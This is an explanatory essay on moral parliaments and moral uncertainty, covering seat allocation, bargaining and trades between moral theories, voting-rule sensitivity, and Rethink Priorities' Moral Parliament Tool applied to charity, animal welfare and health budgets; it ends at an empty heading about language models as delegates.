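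The rule fails when the stakes may be enormous but some reasonable people think there are none. A tax on meat might prevent much suffering, but someone who thinks animals have no moral status may reject it. Barrett and Schmidt argue that even 5% credence that factory farming is wrong should make it look disastrous in expectation, since it kills more than 100 billion animals a year. They do not want to call the objector unreasonable, because they think people are reasonable if their views have a significant chance of being right. They conclude that governments should give public justification considerable weight but may override it when the stakes are high enough. The reason against enforcing a law is stronger when more people object or their objections are more serious.

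This conclusion depends on MEC, which they assume throughout. In a moral parliament, a theory with five delegates out of 100 could get the tax only by trading for it. They suggest bargaining approaches to moral uncertainty may be especially worth investigating here.

On their view, the number of objectors is evidence that the law is wrong, and it also makes the law worse according to theories that value respect or social trust. One might therefore give out seats by credence alone and let the delegates of those theories bargain for people's right to a say. But that right would then be less secure the less probable those theories are, and many democrats think people have a right to a say even when the case for their views is weak.

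### Shares that follow predictions

Shares based on support change as people are born, die or change their minds, while shares based on credence should change with the evidence. A 2018 theorem by Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell describes how shares could change with the evidence in an AI system that acts on behalf of several parties with different beliefs.

Suppose that no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for another, when each party judges the plans by its own beliefs. The theorem shows that the system must then maximise a weighted sum of the parties' expected scores at every step, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but with weights that change. If party i starts with weight wᵢ, its weight after some evidence is proportional to

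wᵢ × Pᵢ(evidence),

where Pᵢ(evidence) is the probability that the party gave to that evidence in advance, given the system's actions. Parties that predict well gain influence, and parties that predict badly lose it.

Hänni and Popper apply this to moral theories that agree about all empirical facts but differ about which moral intuitions the person will have. Suppose two theories start with equal weight. The probability that the person will feel guilty after killing an animal is 80% under the first theory, on which animals have value, and 30% under the second. If she feels guilty, the weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 73% and 27%. If she does not, they become 22% and 78%. The calculation is the same as Bayes' rule for updating credences.

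Each theory's representative would agree to this arrangement in advance because it is a bet on the representative's own predictions. The first expects an average weight of 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 22%, or about 63%, and the second also expects about 63%. They can't both be right, but both prefer the bet to a fixed 50%. Although the theorem is about weights in a sum, delegates could bet seats in the same way, and owners could bet parts of their budgets.

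The result also counts against following one's favourite theory and switching whenever another overtakes it. The theory a person follows today may give little weight to today's decision and a great deal to a later one, while its rival does the reverse. She could then do better by both theories' standards if she followed the rival today and the current favourite later, but the switching rule never allows such a trade.

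### What could count as a moral observation

Hänni and Popper use "moral observation" to mean the intuition a person has when she considers a moral claim. Someone who believes in moral facts can treat these intuitions as measurements of those facts, though not always accurate ones, while someone who doesn't can treat them as signs of what the person having them would value on reflection.

However, moral theories do not usually make predictions about feelings. The claim that animals have no moral value implies nothing about how often people feel guilty for killing them. A prediction requires a further hypothesis about where intuitions come from. A defender of eating meat might attribute the guilt to upbringing and also give it an 80% probability, and the guilt would then leave the weights unchanged. Disputes about ethics would partly become disputes about the causes of moral feelings.

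Repeated intuitions raise a similar problem. Hänni and Popper imagine a person who has the intuition that eating meat for dinner is wrong, and later has the same intuition about a late-night snack. The second intuition adds very little, because any bias behind the first probably affects it too. Suppose that if eating meat is fine, she still has a 10% chance of mistakenly intuiting that it is wrong each time she considers it. If these errors are independent, the probability of three such intuitions is 0.001, and the theory that eating meat is fine loses nearly all its weight. If there is instead a 10% chance that all her intuitions about animals are biased, the probability is still about 0.1. Treating the errors as independent would let a person eliminate almost any theory by asking herself the same question repeatedly.

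Other events could count as moral observations if the theories gave them different probabilities. If people who studied the arguments were more likely to accept a theory when it was true, a survey of those people would be evidence about it. Support for the theory could then affect its share even if no one had a claim to a seat.

### Who gets a seat

Any rule for setting shares gives people a reason to misreport their views. Suppose that six members of a committee have 60% credence in theory A and the other four have 30%. The average is 48%, so A gets a minority of the seats. If all ten claim to be certain of the theory they find more probable, A's share rises to 60%, the fraction of members who favor it. Even someone deciding alone has a reason to deceive himself. George could keep more of his car money by persuading himself that Singer's view is less plausible than he really thinks.

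Many people also have no definite theory to report. *Surveying Ethics* (2022) tested a questionnaire on students and online workers that measures how strongly each person favours the principles of virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, so it can record mixed views. But favouring a principle is not the same as having a credence in a theory. Kansas State University's *Statistics of moral commitments* similarly warns about inferring principles from people's judgements. A person's answers may fit the doctrine of double effect, on which causing harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing it as a means is not, even if she would reject the doctrine if someone explained it to her.

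Credence in a moral theory may seem to make no sense if there are no moral facts, a position that about 26% of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey accept or lean towards. Someone who is unsure whether there are moral facts can ignore the possibility that there are none, because it gives her no reason to prefer any option. If she has 20% credence that no moral theory is true, 48% in A and 32% in B, she can divide the seats 60–40 between A and B. If she is convinced that there are no moral facts, she can still use Hänni and Popper's other reading and assign credences to what she would value on reflection. But the opinions of other people are then much weaker evidence for her, since other people may be learning about their own values rather than hers.

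Harmful views are a harder problem for a society than for an individual. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that it may be irrational to have high credence in a deeply racist view. If seats depend on rational credences, such a view would therefore get few or none, and the view about women drivers would lose most of the delegates that Harman's father gave it. If seats depend on support, however, a racist view with many followers gets many seats. Barrett and Schmidt's test of reasonableness would exclude followers whose views have no significant chance of being right.

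That test seems better than excluding views for being harmful, because judging harm requires settling the moral question first. In the PhilPapers survey, 48% of philosophers thought eating meat was permissible and 18% rejected all animal products. Philosophers in the second group might think the first group's view extremely harmful, but few would call it too improbable to deserve a seat.

A proposal from the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's model would fill the seats with idealised versions of one person. Simulations would show how she might develop from different points in her life and along different paths, and some of the resulting versions would then vote and trade in the parliament. This allows for reflection having no single endpoint. If 70 of 100 versions came to accept one theory and 30 another, both theories would have seats. But the numbers would depend on the choice of starting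 points and paths. A woman who was devout until 30 and then lost her faith would probably have more religious delegates if more of the simulations began in her twenties, and it is hard to see what would make any particular mixture of starting points the right one.

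## Trading influence between longtermist and near-term theories

Each theory's delegates will care more about some decisions than others, however a person assigns the seats. Longtermist delegates, whose theory holds that effects on the far future dominate, may care little whether she keeps a promise to a neighbour but a great deal about where she donates. Near-term delegates may have the opposite priorities. The two sides can then trade, each giving up votes on decisions that matter less to it in return for votes on decisions that matter more.

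People who disagree about ethics can make deals of this kind. Ord's *Moral Trade* describes Victoria, who cares much more about animals than about the cause that matters most to Paul. She gives 1% of her income to Paul's cause only because their deal roughly doubles her impact on preventing animal suffering.

For two theories that disagree about choices X and Y, the condition for a trade is simple. Suppose that winning X is worth x₁ points on the first theory and winning Y is worth y₁, while the figures for the second theory are x₂ and y₂. If each theory has some chance of winning each choice, both can gain by swapping chances whenever

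x₁/y₁ ≠ x₂/y₂.

Only the ratios within each theory matter, so delegates gain nothing if everything is enormously important on their theory. If the two ratios are equal, the delegates have nothing to trade, however strongly they disagree.

### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example with large differences in stakes. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in a common-sense theory. On the utilitarian theory, killing one person is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. On the common-sense theory, helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk, and killing one person is much worse than letting two die.

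| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

On the utilitarian theory, winning the choice about money is worth 19 points and winning the choice about killing is worth 1. The figures are reversed on the common-sense theory.

If Jenny treats this as a single choice among four options, the Nash bargaining solution is to let the two die and fund extinction-risk reduction. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set the disagreement point at the worst score each theory gives to any undominated option, which is −10 for both. This compromise then gains 19 on each theory, so the product of the gains is 361. Either theory's favourite option gives the other theory no gain, which makes the product zero. Lotteries do no better, since moving one percentage point of probability from the compromise to the utilitarian favourite,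 for example, would add 0.01 to the utilitarian score and take 0.19 from the common-sense score. The compromise remains the solution as long as Jenny has at least 5% credence in each theory.

If she instead takes the choices one at a time, the Nash rule has her toss a fair coin for each. Her expected score is then 0 on both theories, when she could have had 9 on both. She also has a one in four chance of killing the one person and giving the money to the homeless, which scores −9 on both. The version of the moral marketplace that avoids lotteries doesn't solve the problem, because every option is tied for most likely. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that any of the four combinations could then be permissible.

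With only two options, the stakes again have no effect. On one theory, the money matters 19 times as much as the killing, but Jenny leaves this out when she considers either choice alone because it is a comparison between the two choices.

### How many decisions to bundle

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds, after a similar problem in decision theory discussed by the statistician Leonard Savage. A small-world model covers one decision, and a grander one covers several together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard the grandest model, which covers everything a person might ever do, as the most fundamental, but nobody could use it. A usable theory therefore needs smaller models that lead to roughly the same recommendations as the grandest one. Since no small model is privileged, the recommendations should also stay the same across a wide variety of them. The Nash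 rule fails this test in Jenny's case.

Newberry and Ord describe the same difficulty as a dilemma for their parliament. If the parliament meets separately for each narrow decision, the person may make a series of choices that is worse according to every theory than another series she could have made. The delegates cannot tell when to concede a decision that hardly matters to them in return for a later one that does. Newberry and Ord trace this to the rule that credence alone sets the number of delegates, which also protects the parliament from fanaticism. Bundling more decisions together reduces the problem, and treating the person's whole life as one decision removes it. But that decision would be intractably complex and offer little or no practical guidance.

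MEC avoids the problem if the theories share a scale. If the numbers in Jenny's table are comparable, letting the two die wins by 19 points to 1 in the choice about killing, and extinction risk wins by 19 to 1 in the choice about money. She makes the same two decisions whether she takes them separately or together, provided both theories treat the issues as independent. But Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that MEC has its own small-worlds problem when it relies on rescaling theories that have no common scale. If Jenny equalised the variances separately for each choice, both choices would be ties. The small-worlds problem is therefore a reason to prefer MEC only where theories are comparable, or where the person can set the scale once and keep it.

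### Plans that a person can decide on

Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that the choice of model need not be arbitrary. A theory of moral uncertainty is for someone trying to decide what to do, so they suggest that her options are the plans she can decide on at the time. They call this decisionism and credit the idea to Brian Hedden. Hardly anyone can decide now on a complete plan for the rest of her life, unless she knows she is about to die, so the grandest model is almost always too large. But nearly anyone could decide on one of Jenny's four combinations. The right model therefore includes both choices, and under the marketplace approach, she should let the two die and fund extinction-risk reduction.

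This answer works well for Jenny, who knows about both choices and can settle them together. It works less well when the choices are spread over time. Suppose she must decide about the killing today and about the money next year. She adopts the compromise plan and lets the two people die today. Next year, the only choice left is between funding extinction-risk reduction and funding the homeless, and the Nash rule for that choice is a coin toss. If she follows it, her expected scores are the averages of (9, 9) and (−10, 10), which are −0.5 and 9.5. The utilitarian delegates would have conceded the killing and ended up slightly worse off than with two coin tosses and no deal. Delegates who foresaw this would refuse the deal. So decisionism needs a further rule requiring a person to carry out earlier bargains, even when she could now decide otherwise.

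It is also unclear how large a plan a person can decide on, and Kaczmarek and colleagues leave the exact conditions open. No one can work out what to do in every possible situation, but adopting a general policy is easy. Jenny could resolve today to follow, in every future conflict, whichever theory has more at stake by its own standards. If that counts as a plan, her options extend over her whole life after all, and comparing such policies properly would be nearly as hard as making Newberry and Ord's all-inclusive decision. If it doesn't, two people with the same credences and the same choices ahead may get different advice because one is better at planning.

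Decisionism is thus a reasonable reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but it only partly solves the problem of choices that are worse on every theory, because decisions beyond a person's planning horizon can still combine badly with those inside it.

### A trade between possible universes

In October 2014 the computer engineer Wei Dai extended this kind of trade to choices that belong to different possible universes, so nobody could face them together.

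Dai noted that people once thought our universe might support unlimited computation, and so perhaps unlimited lives. The best guess now is that the limit is on the order of 10¹²⁰ operations. Dai imagined two people at a time when both possibilities seemed equally likely. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the far future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near future. They agree that if the universe turns out to be limited to 10¹²⁰ operations, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If it turns out to be unimaginably larger, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Tom is happy with these terms, even though they look bad for him, because extra resources are worth so much more to him in the larger universe.

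Delegates in a moral parliament would make similar deals with votes. Those who care about astronomical numbers of lives would trade their influence in small universes for influence in vast ones. The evidence now suggests that our universe is one of the small ones. If the deals stand, near-term delegates should control the parliament, even though 10¹²⁰ operations is a huge number by ordinary standards.

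To see how the trade works, suppose a person has equal credence in a longtermist and a near-term theory, and thinks the universe is equally likely to be small or vast. On the near-term theory, full control of her decisions is worth 1 point in either universe. On the longtermist theory, it is worth 1 point in a small universe and 1,000 in a vast one. On both theories, the value of partial control is proportional to the share held. Without a deal, each theory has half the control in either universe.

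| | No deal | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Longtermist share in the small universe | 50% | 0% |
| Longtermist share in the vast universe | 50% | 75% |
| Expected score, longtermist theory | 250 | 375 |
| Expected score, near-term theory | 0.5 | 0.625 |

Both sides gain, even if they have the same expectations about the size of the universe. Longtermists give up all their control in the small universe in every deal that leaves neither side worse off and that no other deal improves on for both, whether or not the Nash formula is used. This is because near-term delegates need at least as much extra control in the small universe as they give up in the vast one, and longtermist delegates prefer to hold whatever control they have in the vast one. With these straight-line scores, any factor above 1 gives the same result as 1,000.

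Other results do depend on the bargaining rule. If the person has 90% credence in the longtermist theory, the Nash solution still gives near-term delegates complete control of the small universe, although they would have settled for 20%. Now suppose that credences are equal, but the vast universe has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real and control of it is worth a million points on the longtermist theory. Near-term delegates would give up their entire half of the vast universe for about a twentieth of a percentage point of extra control in the small one. The Nash solution instead gives them all the longtermists' control of the small universe. A theory that stakes everything on remote possibilities is easy to exploit in this way because the Nash formula weighs proportional changes in each side's gains. By longtermist standards, even the loss of all control in the 99.9% likely universe is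 tiny compared with what the longtermists gain in the vast one.

### Deals that nobody made

Dai did not endorse the conclusion. Dai still cared about astronomical waste, meaning the value lost when a universe's resources go unused, and asked whether this was a mistake. No parliament had met while the universe's size was unknown, so the argument requires the person to honour a deal that her delegates would have made but never did. Dai compared this to updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before the evidence came in.

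This seems the weakest point of the argument. In Jenny's case, the common-sense delegates have already received what they bargained for by the time they must give the utilitarian delegates what they promised. In Dai's case, the near-term delegates receive their benefit in the real universe, but what they promised in return concerns a universe that does not exist. A person may well think that delegates are owed something only if they have actually done their part of the bargain. An updateless agent would reject this distinction between actual and hypothetical contributions because she judges the policy as a whole.

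The distinction does not rule out deals about future discoveries. Cosmology and the physics of computation are still uncertain, and Dai also asked whether delegates should trade on that uncertainty from now on. Such deals would be as real as any others in a moral parliament. If the person later learned that the universe was much smaller than she had thought, her longtermist delegates would have to give up influence on terms they had actually agreed to.

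One reader of the 2014 post also doubted that a person could keep the near-term side of the bargain. If the universe were vast, she would have to sacrifice so much of her comfort that she would soon work less well, and the deal would be void because only one side could keep it. This limits how much of her time and effort the delegates can trade, but it matters less for money. The same reader thought the argument unnecessary, since anyone who discovers that the universe is vast should shift her donations towards the long term because they would do more good there. This is right if she compares the two theories on a common scale. But in a parliament where seats depend only on credence, learning the size of the universe does not change any delegate's influence unless the delegates have traded.

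Another participant saw no theoretical objection to such deals and thought the parliament should perhaps choose a single policy, with a branch for each way the person's credences might change. This would extend Newberry and Ord's all-inclusive decision to also cover uncertainty about ethics.

Dai argued that banning delegates from trading across possibilities also has a drawback, because a person may then choose one plan when every theory she takes seriously rates another at least as highly. In the model above, banning the deal lowers the expected scores from 375 to 250 and from 0.625 to 0.5.

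### When value stops growing with size

The trade also works only if a share of a vast universe is worth more than the same share of a small one, which may not be true on some longtermist theories. If a theory puts an upper limit on how good things can get, and 10¹²⁰ operations are enough to come close to it, that theory's delegates have no reason to make the trade.

In the 2018 post *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai restates the trade and concedes that a total utilitarian may not accept it. In the comments, Dai guessed that at least 80% of the delegates who care about astronomical waste would value a universe capable of 10 to the power of 10¹²⁰ operations at least 100 times as much as one capable of 10¹²⁰. Another commenter guessed 50% or 60%.

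The remaining longtermists would have more influence in the small universe than their share of delegates, because they would buy some of what the other longtermists sell. Suppose a parliament has 50 near-term delegates, 40 longtermists for whom value keeps growing, and 10 for whom it has a limit. If the 40 sell all their influence in the small universe and the others divide it in proportion to their numbers, near-term delegates have about 83% of the influence there and the remaining longtermists about 17%. Longtermist influence there falls by two-thirds but does not disappear. Dai's conclusion is therefore too strong for anyone who takes seriously the view that value has a limit.

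The 2018 post also suggests that, if our universe is too small to matter much, a total utilitarian could look for ways to affect larger ones. Dai's examples include escaping from a computer simulation into the universe that contains it. The post recommends improving humanity's philosophical competence first, since mistakes about such matters would be easy to make and hard to detect. The possibility of affecting larger universes gives longtermist delegates something to pursue in a small one, but only if their theory assigns real value to such remote prospects.

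### The same problem under a weighted sum

Without a parliament, large numbers usually help longtermist theories. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected moral value pushes a person towards the options that rank highest on total and critical-level views, even if she has little credence in those views. (Critical-level views count a new life as an improvement only if its wellbeing exceeds some threshold.) Their result depends on how many lives there are, whereas Dai's depends on how many there are relative to how many there might have been.

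But Dai noted that a version of the problem affects MEC if a person rescales her theories while unsure how large the universe is. In the model above, the expected value of full control is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500.5 on the longtermist theory and 1 on the near-term theory. To make these equal, she divides the longtermist scores by 500.5. If she then learns that the universe is small, full control is worth about 0.002 on the longtermist theory and still 1 on the near-term theory, so she follows the near-term theory in everything unless her credence in longtermism is above 99.8%. If she learns that the universe is vast, full control is worth about 2 on the longtermist theory, so she follows it in everything if her credence in it is above a third.

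She could avoid these swings by rescaling separately for each possible size, so that both theories have the same weight in either universe. But a life in the vast universe would then count for only a thousandth as much as a life in the small one, which no total utilitarian could accept. If the two theories can be compared directly, she avoids this problem because she does not need to rescale, but she is then exposed to the effect that Greaves and Ord describe.

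### What philosophers have made of it

In a September 2019 forum discussion, *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?* (richard_ngo, 2019), Dai called the problem "a central open problem" for the parliamentary model and for moral uncertainty in general. Dai had found nothing on it in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's preprint or in the doctoral theses of Sepielli and MacAskill. Ord had told Dai that his forthcoming book with MacAskill contained nothing particularly relevant either, because it included hardly any thinking from after 2014.

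One reply suggested giving every delegate the same discount rate, or treating attitudes to time as a separate question, with a delegate for each combination of egoism or altruism and patience or impatience. Its author suspected that the problem might return in another form. It does in the model above, which has no discount rate. The trade there arises only because value grows with size under one theory but not the other. A year later David Manheim wrote that a paper he was writing with Anders Sandberg might partly address the issue.

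The main papers on parliaments since then don't discuss Dai's case. Newberry and Ord discuss trades across decisions but not across possible universes, and Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss nothing close to Dai's case.

Lloyd comes closest to an answer with his rule that people should decide as if they had always had their present credences and evidence. Someone who knows that the universe is small would then act as if her delegates had always known it. They would have had no vast universe to bargain over, so the longtermists would keep their seats. The rule also handles Jenny's case well. When the choice about money arrives, she acts as if she had always known about it, so she bundles it with the killing and gives the utilitarian delegates what they are owed. But the rule excludes deals about facts still to be discovered. A person who does not yet know how large the universe is, and who plans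 to follow Lloyd's rule when she finds out, has a plan that both of her theories rate lower than the trade. Gustafsson rejected My Favourite Theory for much the same fault.

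## Whether a parliament gives a definite answer

Bostrom's model leaves many details open, including whether delegates may trade across possible universes. Before a person can use a moral parliament, she has to choose a voting rule or a bargaining formula, and a formula requires a disagreement point. She also has to set the agenda, meaning which options and decisions the delegates consider and in what order, and decide whether the delegates may agree on a lottery. If most ways of settling these details lead to the same choice, the parliament gives her guidance. Otherwise the answer depends on the details, and she could get almost any answer she liked by picking the right ones.

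### One choice under different rules

Suppose someone has 55% credence in one moral theory and 45% in another, and must choose among three options. Option A scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, option B scores 0.45 on both, and option C scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| MFT, My Favourite Option, or a majority vote without deals | First option |
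| MEC on this scale (totals of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.45) | First option |
| Variance voting | First option |
| Borda count | First option |
| Proportional chances voting, if the person really holds the lottery | 55% chance of the first option, 45% of the last |
| Nash bargaining from the worst-case point, lotteries allowed | The same lottery |
| Nash bargaining from the worst-case point, no lotteries | Middle option |
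| Approval voting, if delegates approve anything that scores at least 0.4 | Middle option |
| Maximin (the best result for the least satisfied theory), no lotteries | Middle option |
| Maximin, lotteries allowed | Fair coin toss between the first and last options |

The two rows for Nash bargaining differ only in whether lotteries are allowed. Without lotteries, the first and last options each leave one theory with no gain, so their products are zero and the middle option wins with 0.45. With lotteries, the 55–45 gamble has a higher product, 0.55^0.55 × 0.45^0.45, or about 0.50. With lotteries banned, the middle option would win even if it scored 0.01 on both theories and the person were 99% sure of the first. If the disagreement point were instead the random dictator lottery, the ban would leave no answer, because each of the three options is worse than that lottery on at least one theory.

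Approval voting depends just as heavily on the threshold. If delegates approve only options that score at least 0.5, the middle option gets no votes and the first wins with 55 votes. Moral theories do not usually specify how good an option has to be for their supporters to approve of it.

The rules also differ in how much a small change in her credences affects the result. If her credence in the first theory fell from 55% to 49%, every rule in the first four rows would switch from the first option to the last. The chances in the lottery would shift by six percentage points, and the rules that now choose the middle option would still choose it.

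Much of this disagreement arises because the middle option is a poor compromise. If it scored 0.6 on both theories, it would win under MEC, variance voting, approval voting, maximin and both forms of Nash bargaining, and delegates in a proportional chances vote would have good reason to agree on it. Only the rules in the first row and the Borda count would still favour the first option, because they ignore how far apart the options' scores are.

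### Voting cycles and the agenda

With three theories, the order of the votes can decide the outcome. Newberry and Ord give an example in which a person has equal credence in three theories that rank three options as follows.

| | First theory | Second theory | Third theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

Suppose two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. These majorities form a cycle, which voting theorists call the Condorcet paradox. A person who followed them might pay a little each time to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and end up with the option she started with.

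Suppose the parliament votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third. If delegates vote for whichever option they prefer, the option that sits out the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order picks the result. The order still decides the result if delegates look ahead. When the first vote is between A and B, they can see that A would lose to C and B would beat C. They are in effect choosing between B and C, so B wins. Under the other two orders, the winners are A and C.

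If delegates vote on all three options at once, the order of votes no longer matters, but the result can still depend on which options are included. With equal credences the vote is a tie. If the first theory has 34% of the delegates and the others have 33% each, A wins. But if B, which was losing anyway, becomes unavailable, the second theory's delegates move to C, which then beats A by 66% to 34%.

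Newberry and Ord call such cycles a major theoretical defect of the parliament. No voting rule can fully remove the difficulty. Ecoffet and Lehman note that, by Arrow's impossibility theorem, a deterministic voting rule must make one theory a dictator if it respects unanimity and compares any two options without regard to the others.

Information about strength of preference can break a cycle. Suppose each theory's best option scores 1 and its worst 0, and the second-best options score 0.9 on the first theory, 0.5 on the second and 0.2 on the third. If these scores share a common scale, B totals 1.9, C 1.5 and A 1.2. B then beats both rivals under MEC, whatever order the options are compared in. But a common scale requires the intertheoretic comparisons that the parliament was meant to avoid.

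### A parliament in software

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, released its *Moral Parliament Tool* in 2024. The tool applies several rules to the same inputs, so users can see the effect of each rule. In a run based on a survey of effective altruists, the rules produced very different portfolios.

The tool describes each worldview by the weight it gives to different beneficiaries, present and future people, creating good as against preventing harm, kinds of value such as pleasure or justice, and risk. Most of these weights run from 0 to 1. The tool's Kantian, for example, gives full weight to humans and none to other animals. Each of the 19 hypothetical projects has a scale, which is how much good it would do if it succeeded and all its effects were fully valued. Each also has a breakdown of who benefits and how, and the chances that it will fail, backfire or do extremely well.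 The tool combines these figures with a worldview's weights to score the project on that worldview.

The user then assigns delegates and chooses one of eight methods. Three are voting rules: approval voting, the Borda count and ranked-choice voting, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest option and transfers its votes until one option has a majority. The others are MFT, MEC, maximin, the moral marketplace and Nash bargaining, which in this tool starts from the marketplace's shares.

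Changing a single factual estimate can matter as much as changing the method. Rethink Priorities tested this with the Cassandra Fund, an imaginary project that raises public awareness of existential threats. Its default scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project, but it does poorly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting when all worldviews have equal representation. When its scale is made ten times larger, it does well under MEC and Nash bargaining but still not under approval voting. The result changes under Nash bargaining because the project has become better relative to the others. Approval voting is less sensitive to the change because under some worldviews, such as one that counts only people alive now, protecting more of the future doesn't make the project any better.

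### Charities and animals

In October 2025, *Navigating donation dilemmas* (Clatterbuck, 2025) introduced versions of the tool for narrower decisions. One, for global health, uses estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell values preventing the death of a child aged five to nine as much as doubling one person's consumption for 134 years. The tool sets the value of preventing that death at 1, so doubling one person's consumption for a year is worth about 0.0075.

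These weights already combine different people's views. As Rethink Priorities explains, GiveWell bases its weights for deaths at different ages 60% on donors' answers, 30% on years of life lost and 10% on one researcher's weights from 2018. In a survey of people similar to those the charities serve, many respondents valued saving lives far above raising incomes. These respondents would have little influence if one took the median answer, but could have a great deal under MEC or maximin.

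The parliament compares four projects. MiracleFeet corrects club foot in children, a second project gives children antimalarial drugs, Heifer International gives poor families farm animals and training, and a fourth provides contraception. Their scores under five worldviews are as follows.

| Worldview | MiracleFeet | Malaria drugs | Heifer | Contraception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's weights | 1,299 | 1,106 | 826 | 454 |
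| Deaths weighted by years of life lost | 1,299 | 1,387 | 826 | 473 |
| Income counts ten times as much | 3,633 | 3,050 | 8,183 | 1,086 |
| Disability counts five times as much | 5,455 | 1,106 | 826 | 1,590 |
| Farmed animals also count | 1,169 | 998 | 366 | 419 |

When all the delegates use GiveWell's weights, MEC gives about 18% of the money to Heifer, even though two other projects score higher. This is because the tool assumes that each extra dollar given to a project does less good than the last. If half the delegates also count farmed animals, Heifer gets less under MEC and the marketplace, and even less under maximin. The methods differ only modestly here because both groups rank MiracleFeet first and the malaria drugs second.

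The table also shows what would happen if all five worldviews had equal numbers of delegates and the parliament could fund only one project. MiracleFeet would win under MEC, maximin, the Borda count and a simple vote. But this agreement depends on the balance of delegates. If the income-focused worldview gains seats and the other four divide the rest equally, Heifer overtakes MiracleFeet once that worldview has 26% of the seats under MEC, or 43% in a simple vote.

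The 26% figure in turn depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Rethink Priorities made the income-focused worldview by multiplying the value of income by ten. Dividing the value of everything else by ten would have described the same worldview with scores a tenth as large. Heifer would then need 78% of the seats to win under MEC, while the simple vote would not change.

Another version divides money among chickens, fish, shrimp and insects. It compares two sets of estimates of how much welfare each animal is capable of relative to a human. The second set relies only on neuron counts and similar measures. Multiplying each estimate by the number of animals a project would affect gives a rough idea of how much welfare is at stake, before allowing for the chance that the project fails or that the animals feel nothing.

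| | Animals affected per $1 million | Value on the main estimates | Value on the neuron-based estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 50 million | 23 million | 1.85 million |
| Fish | 5 million | 1.7 million | 4,200 |
| Shrimp | 1.5 billion | 300 million | 1.32 million |
| Insects | 1 billion | 200 million | 570,000 |

After those allowances, worldviews that use the main estimates strongly favour shrimp and insects, while those that use the neuron-based estimates strongly favour chickens. If each worldview has the same number of delegates, the marketplace funds all four groups. Under Nash bargaining, the delegates agree to move the money for fish to the other three groups, and approval voting gives a similar result. When used to pick a single group, the Borda count and ranked-choice voting both select shrimp. Maximin gives everything to chickens, probably because the neuron-based worldviews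 have much lower scores, so they always count as the least satisfied. If so, maximin depends on the units as much as MEC does, but it favours the theory with the smallest numbers instead of the largest.

In all these cases the inputs are partly guesswork. The charity scores are based on GiveWell's estimates for three projects and an outside evaluation of Heifer, while the animal figures are based on rough averages for leading charities. In *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources*, Rethink Priorities declines to endorse its own model's conclusions because no reliable data exist on the size of the projects' effects.

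### A health budget

In *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues use the same method to represent the people affected by public health decisions. They create six imaginary participants, including a utilitarian, a libertarian and a believer in the "rule of rescue", who gives priority to people in immediate danger. Experts would judge what each project achieves, so participants would only have to supply their values. The six participants can then decide about COVID-19, maternal health or global health without answering new questions.

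The options for COVID-19 were air filtration in schools, enforcement of mask mandates, antiviral drugs for hospitals, research on a better vaccine, and outreach to increase use of existing vaccines. Each participant had equal representation, and additional money was as effective as the money before it.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| MEC | Everything to vaccine research |
| Borda count | Vaccine outreach |
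| Approval voting | Vaccine research and outreach only |
| Moral marketplace | A third each to research and outreach, a sixth each to antivirals and air filtration |
| Maximin | A nearly even split among all five |
| MFT | No answer, since no worldview has the most delegates |

(The marketplace shares follow from the scores in the paper's appendices.) Vaccine projects do well under most of these methods, but their support is weaker than that suggests, since only half the delegates approved of the allocation that won the approval vote.

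Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements* reports results for the same problem under diminishing returns. MEC then gives only slightly more than half the money to the vaccine projects, and maximin favours antivirals. The Borda count and ranked-choice voting still choose outreach.

A less visible assumption, how to combine ratings into a score, matters even more. Under each worldview, a project has ratings on six dimensions, such as the age of the beneficiaries and respect for autonomy. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the dimensions as additive, but the published ratings reproduce the results for MEC and the marketplace only if one multiplies them. If one adds them instead, MEC funds outreach, and vaccine research falls from first place to fourth. In the marketplace, mask mandates go from nothing to a sixth of the budget because they become the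 utilitarian's favourite. Multiplying seems more sensible, since a project that helps only people who don't count under a worldview should score zero on that worldview. Few users would think to ask about this step, though it changes the result as much as switching between voting rules.

The paper also assumes that every project would do equal good if one fully valued its effects. This isolates disagreements about values but is unrealistic. The paper acknowledges that subtracting points may misrepresent theories that absolutely prohibit some acts. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking participants which methods they find fairest, and having them rank the recommendations without knowing which method produced each.

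People's weights may also vary with the subject. Someone might give children priority in medicine but adults priority in questions of political rights. *Accounting for Context* argues that credences in moral theories should change with the context. If so, a single distribution of seats cannot serve for every decision, and the person needs a further rule for reallocating seats.

### Language models as delegates

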